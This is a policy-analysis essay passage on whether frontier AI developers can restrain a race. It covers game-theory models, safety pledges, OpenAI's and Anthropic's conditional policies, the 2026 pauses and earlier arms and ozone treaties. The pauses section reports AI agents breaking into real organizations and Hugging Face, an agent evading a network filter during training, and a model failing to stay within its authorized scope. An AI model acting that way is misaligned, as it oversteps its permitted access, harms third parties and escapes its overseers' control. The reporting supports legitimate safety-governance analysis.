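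Whether the firms race depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual rising risk does. If the hazard is low, the firms race, because either would gain by breaking a permanent slowdown. If it is high, a leader would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does, so racing at all times is not stable. Between these levels, both racing and *pacing* (keeping development in step with safety) are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

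The middle range runs from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, *α* is how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how quickly its rival's progress lowers them. The range is therefore (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so a firm's restraint depends more on trusting its rival when the rival's progress hurts it more.

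One of their examples shows how small the temptation can be. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and they set the hazard at 0.9. If a leader with a small advantage slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.3396 times its initial profit. It would get 0.3448 times by racing from the start, and this difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make it race. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader's decision to slow down would lead to permanent safety.

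The two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether developers should know each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new AI models until release. The longer a firm can hide one, the further ahead it can get before its rival notices, so in the middle range pacing lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can't respond to what they learn, so knowing about a close rival only tempts them to cut corners. They also acknowledge that secrecy could make it harder for teams to build trust and reach an agreement. Pledge-and-review brings its parties back together at intervals, so it is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, which supports disclosing what developers have built but not yet released.

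Competition may reduce disclosure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, which agree about how dangerous their work is and cannot change the rate at which safety improves. Real developers could speed up safety research, and in the model faster safety progress favours pacing. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier still.

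Profit-seeking firms have less reason to be careful than society would like, even if they account for their own losses from a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the minimum value at which releasing a system benefits its developer with the minimum at which it benefits the two competitors jointly. In the winner-takes-all case, the developer's threshold is [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*, where *I* is the cost of release, *π* the probability that it is safe and *D* the loss to each firm if it is not. The joint threshold uses 2*D* instead of *D*. With a cost of 1, a 90 per cent chance of safety and a loss of 10, the developer would release any system worth more than 2.2, but the two firms would be better off jointly if it released only systems worth at least 3.3. Counting losses to the public would make the gap far larger.

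Some experimental evidence suggests that one careless party can change another's behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not only from an appetite for risk. People playing a short game are a rough substitute for companies with boards and regulators, but the result makes the last row of the five-developer table seem a serious possibility. It also suggests that a defector close behind is more disruptive than one far away.

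### The most optimistic developer decides

Disagreement about the danger can lead one developer to defect even if every developer wants what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value, with random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The highest estimate therefore determines whether the action is taken, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high.

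Suppose training a certain system would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and developers' errors in estimating that value are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the system to be beneficial. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 29 per cent with two developers, about 50 per cent with four and 58 per cent with five. With twelve, the number of frontier developers in the broader count, it is 87 per cent.

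If better evidence halved the developers' typical error, the chance of a mistake would fall considerably, to 11 per cent with five developers and 24 per cent with twelve. Shared safety tests could therefore prevent some defections without penalties.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. In one version of their model, the estimated value above which a person should go ahead rises from zero when only one person can act to 0.54 when two can and 1 when four can. Another solution is a majority vote among those who could act. They also cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

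The same problem can affect agreements that need every member's consent, because the most pessimistic member can block a good plan. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that all signatories must ratify as an example. Under the strict entry-into-force rule in Harstad's model, one state's honest mistake could therefore block the treaty.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues themselves mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with the same access would presumably have opposed it. They suggest that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that acting alone may have been useful mainly because past societies were too deferential. The case for acting alone seems weaker for frontier AI, where competition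 already pushes developers forward and a serious mistake could be irreversible.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also objects that people wrongly assume the unilateralist's curse affects all decision-makers. A rational developer would notice that its rivals could have trained the system but chose not to, and would become more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that people can reason this way in practice.

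The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because frontier developers read the same research and hire from the same small group of people. This makes a lone optimist less likely, but it makes it more likely that all the developers are wrong together. Each developer also profits from its own system and so does not judge only for the common good, which means the calculation leaves out a major reason to defect.

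### When a defector matters little

A defector far behind the frontier adds little risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more capable firm's progress creates danger, so a follower can race without adding risk until it overtakes the leader. In the five-developer illustration, if a follower's weaker models carried a risk of 0.5 per cent instead of 2, its defection would raise the total from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent. A defector at the front could do much more damage. If the leader's unrestrained risk were 6 per cent and its restraint would have been as effective as the others', its defection would leave only a little over half of the reduction in total risk.

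This protection disappears as the follower catches up. It lasts longer if the leaders slow down than if they stop, because a leader that slows down can still stay ahead of a follower that is short of resources.

A shortage of chips can also make a defector harmless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Baum's 2020 survey, which counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If all of them could build such a system, the unilateralist's curse would make restraint almost hopeless. But only the United States and China train frontier models today, so nearly all the other programmes lack the means to carry out their plans.

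Strong defences can limit the harm from a defector that has a capable model. If leading developers' models find and help repair software flaws first, a follower's model will have fewer left to exploit a few months later, provided that people install the repairs. Defences against an engineered disease would probably take much longer to build than the current lag between leaders and followers. A defector is therefore likely to be more dangerous in biology than in computer security, even with a model of the same overall ability.

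### A defecting firm and a defecting state

Whether anyone can stop a defector depends on whether it is a firm or a state. Barrett notes in *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006) that states can use taxes and regulations to compel citizens and corporations to supply public goods, but no world government can compel states. An agreement among states must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it.

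A government that has passed the necessary laws can order a firm to stop a training run, cut off its electricity or prosecute its managers. In the five-developer illustration, if a government stopped the defector after three months and restored its safeguards, the total risk that year would be about 1.4 per cent instead of 2.8. But the government has to find out about the run and want to stop it. If it sees the firm as a source of growth or military power, it may protect the firm, and then the state is defecting too.

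National laws also reduce the number of decision-makers, which is worthwhile when there are few frontier states. With the same errors as before, the chance that someone goes ahead with a harmful system falls from 87 per cent with twelve independent developers to 29 per cent with two governments that control them, assuming that governments judge no worse than developers. Some risk remains because, as Bostrom and colleagues warn, deferring to national law would only move the unilateralist's curse to the level of nations, where the most optimistic nation would allow the action.

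When a state defects, the others can only make defection less attractive. Barrett explains that a punishment works only if it hurts the defector enough and the states imposing it are better off than if they didn't. For example, if the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes, each can credibly threaten to pollute again if the other does. When an agreement has many members, resuming pollution mainly harms the states that are still cooperating, which is one reason other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol without the United States.

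Threats to retaliate are therefore more credible when there are only two frontier states. But retaliating by resuming unrestrained training also increases the danger to the state that does it. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of permanent racing can sustain pacing between two firms when the hazard is moderate, and they think their results might apply to the United States and China. If the hazard is high enough, the threat is no longer credible, because the state making it would rather slow down than race for ever. Withholding chips or market access would be a safer penalty, since it slows the defector without adding a second unrestrained developer. Fudenberg and Koh also cite proposals to deter defection by threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres, which would clearly risk war.

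The consequences also depend on which state defects. If the United States restrained its developers and China did not, a dangerous capability would be delayed by about as long as China lags behind the United States, or somewhat longer if Chinese developers struggled without American models to copy. If China restrained its developers and the United States did not, the frontier would advance just as fast, because American firms already lead. Chinese restraint would reduce the number of developers taking risks, but it would delay dangerous capabilities mainly by allowing an American pause to last longer than a few months.

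## What has happened when AI developers held back voluntarily?

A model of racing firms assumes what each firm gains by holding back, but there is also a short record of what real developers have done. Since 2023 they have signed several voluntary texts on safety, and in 2026 three American firms stopped or delayed part of their work although no law required it. The texts show who has promised what, and the pauses give some idea of what firms do when they have something to lose by holding back.

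### Who has signed what

Four texts cover most of the twelve developers at or near the frontier. The oldest is *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published and sixteen companies agreed to in May 2024. Each company decides when risks from its models would become intolerable and how it will keep them below that level. According to the UK government's announcement, in the extreme case the companies will not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot sufficiently mitigate. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). These commitments are the closest developers have come to pledge-and-review, since each company writes its own under shared headings, but the companies hold no regular joint review.

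Seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024. They promised to put someone in charge of safety, have experts attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and tell the public about their models' limits (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024). Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some wording identical to the Seoul text but a large difference on red lines. The Seoul companies promise to set red lines and plan what they will do if a model crosses one, while the Chinese companies promise only to define "realistic safety risk baselines", with no stated consequence. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to lift the economy. A framework that Chinese institutes published in July 2025 added commitments to prevent frontier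 risks and cooperate more internationally, according to 汪 (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*.

The EU's code of practice, also from July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and companies that sign it agree to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going further with it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta refused the whole code (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

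The newest text is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. It asks each company for four layers of control, described in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. None of these layers requires a company to stop training. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord also creates no new legal duties, though its signatories agreed to meet regularly and left open turning the measures into law.

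| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | No | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | No | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | No | Signed | Signed |
| SpaceX (as xAI) | Signed | No | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | No | Refused | Signed |
| Zhipu | Signed | Signed | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | Signed | No | No |
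| Baidu | No | Signed | No | No |
| ByteDance | No | Signed through its cloud company | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Signed | No | No |
| Tencent | No | Signed | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | Not among the first signatories | No | No |

Six of the twelve developers, all Chinese, have joined neither of the texts that contain a promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high, so they could train such a model without breaking a promise. Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese model on the index cited earlier, appears on none of the four lists. No single text covers all twelve, and Zhipu is the only one to have signed both an international text and the Chinese commitments.

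But a company that doesn't sign a pledge may still be constrained. The AI Act applies to Meta's models in Europe whether or not Meta signs the code. Chinese companies also have close ties to their government. Singer points out that the alliance behind the Chinese commitments answers to the industry ministry, and that the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A pledge from DeepSeek may therefore be an early sign of what Beijing will require.

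Signing a commitment constrains a company very little when the company sets its own threshold. A company that signed the Seoul commitments can change its threshold if it becomes inconvenient, much as a state can set itself a weak climate target under the Paris Agreement.

### Did they keep their promises?

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as outside testing, reporting vulnerabilities and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) is the most systematic check of such promises. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was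 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

The method probably understates compliance with the promise to protect model weights, because companies have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements. The scores for outside testing and public reporting are more informative, since a company that does these things has little reason to hide them. The spread between companies matters more for an agreement than the average, because a high score for OpenAI offers little reassurance if the danger depends on the least careful developer.

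The record of compliance with the Seoul commitments is thinner. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged in 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their promises. It also noted that DeepSeek was missing from the July 2025 framework. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek had changed its position, because the framework was partly a plan for future work, and DeepSeek and other companies had reportedly just published accounts of how they carried out the first set of commitments.

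### Promises that depend on rivals

Two of the leading developers have safety policies that take their competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. A Critical model would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without adequate safeguards, and to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the necessary safeguards.

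The exception is in a short passage on marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

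OpenAI's exception for relaxing safeguards when a rival offers an unguarded model makes sense for weakest-link risks such as misuse, because OpenAI's refusals then protect fewer people. It is much harder to justify for accidents, because a second careless developer adds a second source of danger. In that case, a strict reading of OpenAI's own condition on overall risk would forbid the change.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared. Their concern is understandable, because the requirement to stay "more protective" than the other developer sets no fixed minimum. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the requirement while giving up most of its own. The real limit is the condition on overall risk. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company has met that condition, although the board can reverse the decision.

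Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause training. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer, had committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that this applied whenever the company could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with a list of what the company expects to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

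The difference between the lists is largest for the most advanced systems. For AI that could do the work of a large research team, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that even leading states could not steal the model or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Acting alone, the company promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and regular public reports on risk, but it does not guarantee that these will be enough.

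Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful one paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

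An appendix then sets out when competitors' conduct would lead Anthropic to delay. It covers three situations:

- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
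- *All close competitors are careful.* If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good.
- *One competitor finds a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it need not delay anything.

That leaves a gap where a race is most dangerous. If two developers are close together and one is careless, neither commitment to delay applies, because the first requires Anthropic to have a clear lead and the second requires all competitors to be careful. A Chinese developer half a year behind might well count as about to have such a model, so a single firm like Moonshot could prevent the second commitment from taking effect. Similarly, the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model takes only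 as much precaution as its lead allows.

The two companies also treat uncertainty about their competitors differently. OpenAI may relax its strict safeguards only after confirming that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic may follow its own plan unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors that requires it to delay. A lack of information therefore keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place but lets Anthropic go ahead. Since developers know little about one another's unreleased models, the burden of proof could matter more than the wording of either promise. A common review that showed developers each other's safety measures would make Anthropic's conditional commitment much more likely to bind.

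Critics of the change reply that the old promise had no such condition. It took the form "if a model can do this, we will have that protection in place, and we will delay if necessary", and few readers would have assumed an exception for when rivals did not do the same. Defenders point out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Both points seem right, though Anthropic had benefited from a reputation for having bound itself.

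Whether the change makes the world safer depends on how much a careful firm contributes by staying at the frontier, which neither side can show. If other developers adopt Anthropic's safety methods, a long pause could do more harm than good. If they do not, Anthropic's argument would justify almost any developer in continuing, because every developer can believe it is more careful than the rest. The policy does at least state what would change the company's conduct. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to judge every relevant developer's safety case, with national rules aligned across countries. The security requirements would also become lighter, because developers bound by the same rules would no longer need to guard as heavily against theft by one another. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

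### The pauses of 2026

Within months, three companies had held something back.

| Developer | Trigger | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into three organizations during faulty tests | Cyber tests by outsiders and some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its Astra model neared the Critical level | Training that prepares its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
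| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got round network controls during training | Most work on its most capable models | No end date at the start |
| OpenAI, late September | In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | The public release planned for October | No new date at the time |

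Both summer pauses began with accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. At the end of that month, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations since April because it had set up tests wrongly. On 31 August, Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It kept selling and releasing models, and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

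In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI gave its account of the August pause and classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's 2025 framework required a halt when a model reached that level, until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had always said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, and on 18 August it was doing so, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two days after classifying Astra as Critical, OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers.

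OpenAI stopped, strengthened its controls and went on, which is what the framework was meant to bring about. But it also rewrote the rule in the first weeks the rule had any force, and no outsider had to approve the new version. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing OpenAI needs. If that applied to all its work, the extra computing over a year would exceed what OpenAI would forgo by stopping completely for two weeks, which is about 4 per cent of a year. A lasting overhead of this kind may be better evidence of restraint than a short pause, but outsiders would find it much harder to check.

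OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that evaded a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition that did not depend on its rivals' progress. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

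Even with this pause, much of the business continued. On 29 September, OpenAI presented new products, including a personal assistant, meant to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Competitors also kept launching models. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, SpaceX released Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek released a test version of a new model. Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Anthropic's and OpenAI's summer pauses overlapped, but each company was dealing with its own accidents, so the overlap doesn't suggest that they coordinated.

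In late November OpenAI acknowledged that the September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. It did not say by how much. It used the experience to argue for common standards, so that developers who put safety first would not fall behind. The argument resembles Anthropic's in February, except that OpenAI made it after pausing and Anthropic made it before.

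In these cases, three developers stopped, at least partly and for a while, which counts against the strongest claim about racing, that no developer will stop while its rivals continue. The cases also suggest that a written promise to pause is a poor predictor of whether a developer will pause. Anthropic held back work even though it had dropped its promise five months before it disclosed the breaches.

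These pauses provide very little evidence about whether developers would hold back in the harder case, when a model works well and the danger is only a forecast. The one pause known to have ended within weeks, OpenAI's in August, lasted about two weeks. Chinese developers trail by six and a half months, so no follower had time to catch up. Each pause also followed an embarrassing failure at the firm itself, which gave managers commercial and legal reasons to stop. Without such a failure, a developer has much less reason to hold back.

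The sample is also biased, since outsiders learn of the pauses that companies announce but rarely of the ones they considered and rejected. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A full count would include such decisions, but nobody knows how many there were.

### Calls to slow down together

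In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps to solve the problem of pausing alone: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed and would match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI.

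OpenAI has since acted on its promise. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that four research organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work on OpenAI's premises to examine the behaviour, safeguards and monitoring of its models. The arrangements include talks with employees, rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. This is a small success for reciprocity, because one firm moved first and a rival promised to match it, then began to do so within about two months. But hosting outside evaluators takes away little of a developer's lead, and no developer has yet matched another on the second step, which concerns the pace of development itself.

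On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of AI progress and of how well developers can monitor their systems. The same day, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". VOA quotes him as saying it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He urged researchers to depart from the "default path", but the passages VOA reports do not commit Meta to slowing down.

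Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the most specific proposal on 30 November. "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people," Altman wrote in a post reproduced in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the system.

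A shared limit requires a shared measure, and OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. OpenAI published its own progress on the measure even though competitors could learn from it. Perplexity has some advantages as a basis for an agreement, because it is a single number that developers already calculate routinely and can calculate before release. However, the figures are comparable only if everyone uses the same hidden text, and later training can make a model much more dangerous without improving its predictions. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore be easy to evade.

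The proposal would also apply only if the whole industry adopted it. OpenAI argues that the industry must set the standards collectively, and People Matters reports no promise to observe the limits if others refuse. OpenAI's pause in September was unconditional, so its position now resembles Anthropic's, in which a firm pauses alone after an accident but accepts a lasting limit only if others do too.

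Some of the developers needed for a joint slowdown are unwilling. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had cited Meta's own delay. He argues that companies already stop when they have reason to. Events in 2026 partly support this, but the argument depends on each company noticing a danger in time, and OpenAI and Anthropic both learned of the dangers in their own models only after those models had broken into other organizations. Wang's essay two months later suggests that Meta's leaders may disagree with one another.

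President Trump has refused on behalf of the American government. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, according to VOA, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called it "almost completely good", though he added that people had to watch it. The White House accord fits that position. Basu calls it a formal adoption of self-regulation, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei also signed, but told reporters it was only "a start". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded to Wang's essay by demanding an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

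Beijing has offered no restraint on the pace of development either. After Trump's November meeting with Xi Jinping, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. That promise does not limit how fast companies build AI, and VOA notes that it appeared in no written statement. The proposals for a common pace described here all came from executives of American companies. These proposals would need the agreement of seven Chinese developers, and only one of them, Zhipu, has signed a promise to hold back a model whose risks it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

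## How did earlier agreements work when few states held the capability?

Company pledges cover only part of frontier AI development, and very little of it in China, so a lasting limit on training would probably need a treaty between governments. The four earlier treaties below dealt with things that only some states could build or do: battleships, gases that damage the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and nuclear tests. Their rules about who had to join differed widely.

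| Treaty | States with the capability | Condition for taking effect | What defectors did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five main naval powers | All five ratify (met in August 1923) | Japan gave notice in 1934 | Ended for everyone after 1936 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Around twenty producers of CFCs | 11 ratifications covering two thirds of world consumption (met by January 1989) | Illegal factories in China made a banned gas in the 2010s | Every UN member joined, and CFC production almost ended |
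| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five that had tested a weapon | Three named governments and 40 others ratify (met in March 1970) | India tested in 1974 without having joined; North Korea joined, left and tested | About 190 parties; nine states have nuclear weapons |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Six that had tested, among 44 with reactors | All 44 ratify (not met) | India, Pakistan and North Korea tested without having signed | Not in force, but tests are now rare |

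### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building large new warships. In 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit their fleets. Their agreement, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), set long-term ceilings for battleships and other large gun-armed ships. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These shares give an effective number of 4.1, more than twice the figure for AI computing power.

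The treaty listed 28 American capital ships for scrapping or conversion, 13 of them unfinished, and 16 Japanese ones, six of them unfinished. With a few exceptions, no power could start building a new capital ship for ten years. This was a deep agreement, although Congress might have cancelled some of the American ships anyway.

Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the limits also applied to its strongest rival. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō saw that a mutual reduction would make the American fleet less of a threat to Japanese interests. China might reason the same way about a limit on AI training, since without one the United States could outbuild it by a wide margin.

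The five powers did not need other states to join, because they controlled what their own shipyards built for those states. No yard could build a warship for a non-member that exceeded the treaty's limits. Each government had to tell the other four about any contract to build a warship for a non-member, and no party could sell or give one of its own warships to a foreign navy. An AI agreement could similarly apply its limits to foreign customers who rent data centres in the member states.

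However, the limits capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but not of cruisers, which only had to stay under 10,000 tons each. The powers therefore competed in cruisers until the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London in 1930 to limit those too. The London treaty also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. A limit on AI training could leave a similar gap if developers could get the same improvement from computing that the limit did not count.

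The treaty ended because Article 23 let any one power terminate it for all five, on or after 31 December 1936, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratios and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed, so Japan acted alone. He added that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy.

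Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, replied for the United States that nations' right to equal security did not mean equal armaments. Japan then left the 1935 London conference, which was supposed to find a replacement for the treaty. In 1937 it began building the battleship Yamato, which displaced over 60,000 tons, far above the treaty's limit of 35,000.

Even without the exit rule, the other four would probably not have kept to their limits for long, because their ceilings made sense only if Japan had one. Having fifty more members would not have kept Japan in either. The two-year notice period did help by giving the others time to prepare. In AI, two years is more than three times China's estimated lag, but that much notice would protect the remaining members only if they could check that the departing state was still complying.

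### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Factories in around twenty states made them in the 1980s, but most of the output came from the United States, western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. As with AI, the producers were mostly companies.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect with few members. UNEP's *Article 16* required at least 11 ratifications from parties representing two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, an early version of the double threshold that the Paris Agreement later used. The rule named no state, so only a very large consumer could delay the treaty on its own. When the protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, 29 countries and the European Economic Community had ratified it, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol*.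 Few of the early members were developing countries, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

Joining then became attractive because members restricted trade with outsiders. In its original form, UNEP's *Article 4* worked in stages:

- Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled gases from non-parties.
- Within three years they had to list products containing the gases, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those too, except for members that had objected to the list.
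- From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the gases to non-parties.
- Members also had to discourage exports of the relevant technology and stop giving new subsidies for equipment that would help non-parties make the gases.

A non-party could avoid the import bans if a meeting of the members found that it was fully complying with the limits. The bans therefore penalized states for failing to comply, not for refusing to sign. The restrictions could persuade states to join and also stop production from moving abroad. Brack, in a chapter on these measures, reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more.

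Members also made the treaty easier for poorer states. According to the *Montreal Protocol* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, industrial countries had to end production and consumption of halons, a related group of gases used in fire extinguishers, by 1994, while developing countries had until 2010. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for the change, and China and India joined the treaty over the next two years. Substitutes also helped, since companies such as DuPont could sell them to the same customers.

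In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although all members of the Montreal Protocol were supposed to have stopped making it by 2010. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities acted against illegal producers. The illegal production slowed the recovery of the ozone layer for a few years but did not cancel other countries' cuts, because the damage depends on total emissions. Scientists detected it from air samples, without access to any factory.

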